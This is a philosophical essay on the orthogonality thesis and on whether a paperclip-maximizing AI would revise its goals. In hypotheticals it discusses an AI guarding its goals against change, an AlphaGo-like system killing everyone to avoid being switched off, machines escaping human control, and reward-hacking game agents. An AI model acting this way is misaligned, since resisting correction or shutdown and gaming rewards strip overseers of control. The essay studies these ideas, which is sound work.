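Bostrom also argues that most agents have a reason to protect their final goals. If the machine still wants paperclips next year, there will be more paperclips, so it now has a reason to stop anyone from changing what it wants. The argument applies only to final goals, because an intelligent agent will readily give up a plan when it finds a better one.

Häggström (2021) argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that a machine whose goal is to maximize paperclips would keep that goal even if it reconsidered it. Suppose something prompts the machine to ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Since it hasn't changed its goal yet, it would judge both options by the number of paperclips they lead to, and switching would probably lead to fewer.

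An agent can sometimes serve its final goals by changing them. It might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises so that others will trust it, or delete part of a complicated goal because storing it takes too many resources. In Häggström's example, a more powerful machine captures the paperclip maximizer and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. The captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the maximizer obeys, but will destroy the maximizer and every paperclip the captor can find if it refuses. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the maximizer rewrites its goal.

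These exceptions are not cases of correction, because the agent has changed its final goal for an excellent reason but hasn't discovered that paperclips are worthless or that ecosystems matter.

No defender of the guise of the good seems to have answered Bostrom's argument directly, but the view suggests an answer. Suppose Daniel wants to live in the village because living there seems good to him. He has a reason to refuse an injection that would make him indifferent to the village, since it would remove his desire without showing that anything was wrong with it. But he has no reason to want an injection that would keep him longing for the village even if he found out that living there was worthless. If the machine wants paperclips in the same way, it has a reason to guard its goal against hackers and blackmailers, but also a reason to drop it if paperclips no longer seem good.

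The biologist Patrik Lindenfors came close to this reply when he asked Häggström why such an intelligent machine couldn't realize that ecosystems were worthier than paperclips by some more fundamental measure. Häggström answered that the goal of a machine that did so would have been, from the start, to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not to maximize them.

An example with invented numbers shows why this distinction matters. Suppose a machine is 80 per cent confident that paperclips are good, and thinks that otherwise something else is. It values a universe full of whatever is really good at 100. If it makes paperclips without inquiring further, its expected value is 80. An inquiry that is certain to find the answer, but reduces the value achieved by 5, raises the expected value to 95, so the machine should inquire. A second machine simply wants paperclips, and values a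 universe full of them at 100 whether or not they are good. If it would act on the result, the same inquiry reduces its expected value from 100 to 75, because it loses 5 and runs a 20 per cent risk of a universe without paperclips. It should therefore refuse to inquire. For Häggström, only the second machine is a paperclip maximizer.

A defender can object that Häggström's description doesn't fit ordinary desires. The sisters who found fame hollow had wanted fame, and their desire didn't include the condition that it would last only until something better came along. Similarly, a woman who believes the shop is open will change her mind if she finds it shut, but her belief is only about the shop. How a state responds to evidence needn't be part of its content. Häggström also concedes that his answer is slightly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable final goal of the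 kind in question.

Even so, the reply doesn't show that the paperclip maximizer would stop making paperclips. Paperclips might keep seeming good to it no matter what it learned. Engineers might also be able to build a machine that pursues paperclips without wanting them the way Daniel wants to move.

### Machines that can reflect on anything

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, doubt that a machine could be clever enough to escape human control and still never question its goal. They distinguish instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach a given goal, from human-like general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on goals. They accept the orthogonality thesis for instrumental intelligence but see no good reason to believe it for general intelligence, and they think only a general intelligence would be beyond human control.

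Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. On the usual story, it realises that it can't win if somebody turns it off and that killing everyone would improve its chances, but it never realises that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find this arbitrary, because a machine that can consider its power supply should also be able to consider whether it ought to be playing. People do this easily, as when an adult lets a child win at chess because the point of the game was for both of them to enjoy it.

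Häggström replies that being able to consider a thought is different from being able to accept it. The machine can consider whether killing everyone has negative utility, just as it can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese. But if it cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, and killing everyone wouldn't by itself reduce its wins. So it rejects the thought as false, and rejecting false thoughts is part of being intelligent.

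This definition treats "good" much as Hobbes did, as a word for whatever serves the speaker's wants. It is the wrong definition if the machine's goal itself involves a view of what is good. Häggström also considers definitions that don't mention the machine's goal, such as one on which "negative utility" means more violations of the Ten Commandments. The machine could then agree that killing everyone has negative utility but have no motive to avoid it.

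In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung (2024) also distinguishes understanding morality from caring about it. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence is independent of final goals, not that it is independent of moral reasoning. A superintelligent machine might write the best ethics papers in the world. But if it ultimately wants only paperclips, it has no motive to revise its goal in light of those papers, since it would then make fewer paperclips.

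Dung assumes that something can motivate the machine only if it contributes to goals the machine already has. This is close to Sinhababu's rule that reasoning can change a desire only if its premises include another desire. Gregory would reject Dung's assumption, because on his view a change in the machine's beliefs about reasons would be enough to motivate it. So Dung's defence of Bostrom's thesis depends on a Humean view of motivation, although the thesis itself officially doesn't.

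Railton thinks intelligence and ethics may be connected through learning. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a reliable capacity to notice ethically relevant features of a situation and respond to them appropriately. In a passage that Dung quotes, he considers whether this capacity shares a root with the capacity to respond to evidence. If it does, ethical responsiveness might be hard to remove from a highly intelligent system without damaging its ability to solve other problems. His evidence includes the cognitive deficits of psychopaths.

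Dung points out that Railton doesn't say a superintelligence *must* be moral, so the two views are strictly compatible. Still, if immoral superintelligence were possible but very unlikely, there would be much less to worry about. Dung's distinction between understanding and caring is also less effective against Railton, since responding appropriately to somebody's pain presumably takes more than recognising it. The weakness in Railton's suggestion is that psychopaths are evidence mainly about human brains, and a machine that learned differently might not need the same connection.

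### Moral truth and motivation

Moral realists have a more direct objection. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) examined moral realism as a possible weakness in theories like Bostrom's. In his 2021 paper, he explains that moral realism would change the machine's goal only if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and any such agent that knew them would act on them. He calls these three claims together the Moral Realism Tall Order. If they are all true, the machine will give up making paperclips unless morality requires it to make them.

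Bostrom thinks his thesis could survive even if moral facts motivate everyone who fully comprehends them, because an agent might plan perfectly and still lack some faculty needed to comprehend them. The online essay *The Domain of Orthogonality* argues instead that self-motivating moral truths would rule out a large part of his graph of intelligence against goals. Which of them is right depends mainly on whether an agent could excel at everything else and still be very bad at comprehending moral facts.

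The Tall Order might not protect people even if it is true. If the true morality were to maximize pleasure, a machine that followed it might convert human brains into whatever arrangement of matter produced the most pleasure per kilogram. The Tall Order is also not the only alternative to Bostrom's thesis. Following a suggestion by Stuart Armstrong, Häggström describes an agent's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. The path could end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is true, but at only one point if the Tall Order is true. There might instead be several possible end points, which is roughly what we should expect if Tenenbaum is right that different conceptions of the good can be equally correct.

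Dung discusses a version of the objection that relies on motivational internalism, the view that moral judgements always motivate. He cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 per cent of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41 per cent towards internalism. If these views were independent, about 27 per cent of the specialists would hold both. The true figure is probably lower, since realists are, Dung thinks, more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists also claim only that moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and the machine might be neither.

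Dung argues that even if the strongest form of internalism is true, it doesn't limit what anyone can build. A professor of moral philosophy might give excellent advice and never feel the slightest pull to follow it. Most internalists accept that such a person could exist, and deny only that he sincerely judges that he ought to do what he recommends. Similarly, if a machine says that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips, internalism implies that it hasn't made a genuine moral judgement, which Dung calls "not comforting."

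### Goals without desires

The same reply may defeat the guise of the good. Suppose nobody can want something unless it seems good to them. If a machine made paperclips although nothing seemed good to it, we should conclude that it didn't *want* to make them, but it would still make them. Similarly, Quinn's radio man may have no desire to turn radios on, but he still turns them on.

Bostrom's thesis is about goals, which may not require desires in this sense. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong says informally that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. If it ends up making ice cream in any circumstances, ice cream is among its goals. The radio man has a goal by this standard, and so would the machine, whichever theory of desire is correct.

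A defender could reply that the guise of the good is a claim about agency, not just about the word "desire". Perhaps an agent can choose among a wide range of actions only if it treats some things as worth doing, as Tenenbaum's account of the good as a formal end suggests. But the machine could treat making paperclips as the thing worth doing. Dung says that to undermine the orthogonality thesis, one would have to show that an agent needs particular final goals to have or learn certain abilities. Showing that every agent must see *something* as good wouldn't be enough.

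Internalism still differs from the guise of the good, because it doesn't apply to a machine that makes no moral judgements, however much the machine wants paperclips. But if the guise of the good is true, any machine that wants paperclips has a view about what is good, and this view can be mistaken. To avoid that kind of mistake, the machine would have to pursue paperclips without wanting them.

### Learning where a goal came from

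If a machine's final goals did respond to argument, people might not like the results. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) consider how machines might respond to arguments, like Street's, that natural selection shaped human values without tracking what is good. They compare this influence to a pill that makes you believe baobab trees are native to Australia. If you learned that you held the belief because somebody gave you the pill, you would no longer have any justification for it, though you wouldn't have learned that it is false.

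Suppose the paperclip maximizer learns that a programmer chose its goal at random. The choice had nothing to do with the value of paperclips, just as the pill has nothing to do with trees. On desire-as-belief, a rational machine would stop believing it had a reason to make paperclips, and so stop wanting to make them. On the appearance view, paperclips might seem as good as before, but the machine would have no reason to trust this appearance.

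A machine that wanted people to be happy could use the same argument against its own goal. Its designers, unlike the hurried programmer, may have chosen that goal because they thought happiness was good. But if natural selection gave them that belief regardless of whether it was true, their good intentions don't show that happiness is good. Dale and Saad warn that machines might change their values in response to such arguments whether or not the arguments are sound.

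Debunking arguments differ in how many values they call into question. Some apply only to particular values, such as those concerning retribution, and a machine could correct these by relying on the rest. According to the most ambitious version, all human values are deeply mistaken and nobody can find better ones. A machine that accepted this version would lose its reason to make people happy without gaining a reason to do anything else.

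### Possible, easy or likely

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for several claims. Jessica Taylor's essay *The Obliqueness Thesis* finds the main ambiguity in Bostrom's words "could in principle", since every combination of goal and intelligence might be possible even if some are far more natural than others. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes people for defending the claim that a hostile superintelligence is possible and then reasoning as if they had shown that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated in practice.

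Armstrong defends the claim about possibility by arguing that denying it has consequences he finds incredible. If no highly intelligent agent could have the goal of maximizing paperclips, then a human society with enormous resources and a million years to work on the problem couldn't design such an agent. Nor could that society maximize paperclips itself, however motivated it was.

Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online encyclopedia entry, describes a stronger claim, that an intelligent agent with a strange goal is no harder to create than the goal is to compute. In its example, an alien offers humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip, and people would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of them.

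A defender of the guise of the good can rightly point out that people offered wealth to make paperclips would want the wealth, not the paperclips. This doesn't help the defender much, because these people could still plan to make paperclips without seeing them as good in themselves. Engineers could presumably write a program that searched for plans in the same way and carried out the best one, without offering it any money.

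In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) reject the claim that, in *every* environment, nearly any goal is compatible with nearly any level of intelligence, because of cases like the machine that changes its goal under threat. They don't reject the weaker claim that each combination is possible in *some* environment.

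| Claim | What it implies about the paperclip maximizer | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| A highly intelligent agent can have nearly any goal | One could exist | A reason why no efficient system could have this goal |
| Strange goals add no difficulty of their own | It is no harder to create than a similar machine with an equally simple goal | Some abilities require particular goals |
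| Goals and intelligence are compatible in every environment | It could keep its goal anywhere | A captor who rewards it for changing its goal |
| Goals and intelligence are unrelated in practice | Greater intelligence makes its goal no less likely | Training, competition or reflection that favours other goals |

The guise of the good matters most to the claim about practice, because the agents that engineers actually build might have desires that respond to reasons. Dung gives some evidence on the other side. Most advanced systems are trained with reinforcement learning, which teaches a system to do whatever earns it the most reward. He says developers can train a system to excel at earning nearly any reward, however pointless. Some game-playing programs have learned to collect points by going round in circles instead of playing the game as intended. But he leaves open whether a system could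 acquire a superintelligence's wide-ranging abilities by pursuing just any reward.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that the orthogonality thesis doesn't apply to language models. An agent in the real world faces too many possibilities to evaluate them all, so it needs some sense of what is relevant, and Heylighen thinks values provide it. Language models learn from human writing, so they absorb human values along with human knowledge. He also denies that they have goals of their own. His argument is a plausible account of how a model knows what matters to people. But a machine could use that knowledge to decide what was relevant to making paperclips, just as a swindler uses his understanding of what his victims care about to cheat them.

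The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible but doubts that it would outcompete its rivals. Whenever its understanding of physics improved, it would have to work out again what counted as a paperclip. Rivals that pursued intelligence and power directly would avoid this extra work. The essay predicts that the winners will value intelligence itself, rather than paperclips or human morality. It grants that a paperclip maximizer might win early and disable its rivals, but argues that staying in control would still take a great deal of thought.

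That reply seems weak, because the machine could do all this thinking for the sake of paperclips. Even if the prediction came true, it wouldn't show that anyone's desires had been corrected. The paperclip maximizers would have lost because their goal took too many resources, not because they had found out that paperclips were worthless. An agent that valued only intelligence might be making just as great a mistake.

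*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) distinguishes wisdom, which is judging whether a goal is worth pursuing, from intelligence, which is pursuing a goal already given. The paper points out that if intelligence implied wisdom, Bostrom's orthogonality thesis would be false. But it uses that thesis to support the distinction, so the distinction is not independent evidence for the thesis.

Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, thinks machines might come to share human values naturally, either by discovering moral truths or because evolution tends to produce similar moralities. But she thinks this will fail if people control machines by force, because autonomous agents won't willingly preserve norms used to suppress them. If desires are beliefs about reasons, this doesn't quite follow. Suppose a machine has learned that honesty is good from makers who only wanted it to be obedient. Honesty doesn't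 become worthless because they benefit from it. Their motive would give the machine a reason to check what they had taught it, and if they were right about honesty, it might find that out too.
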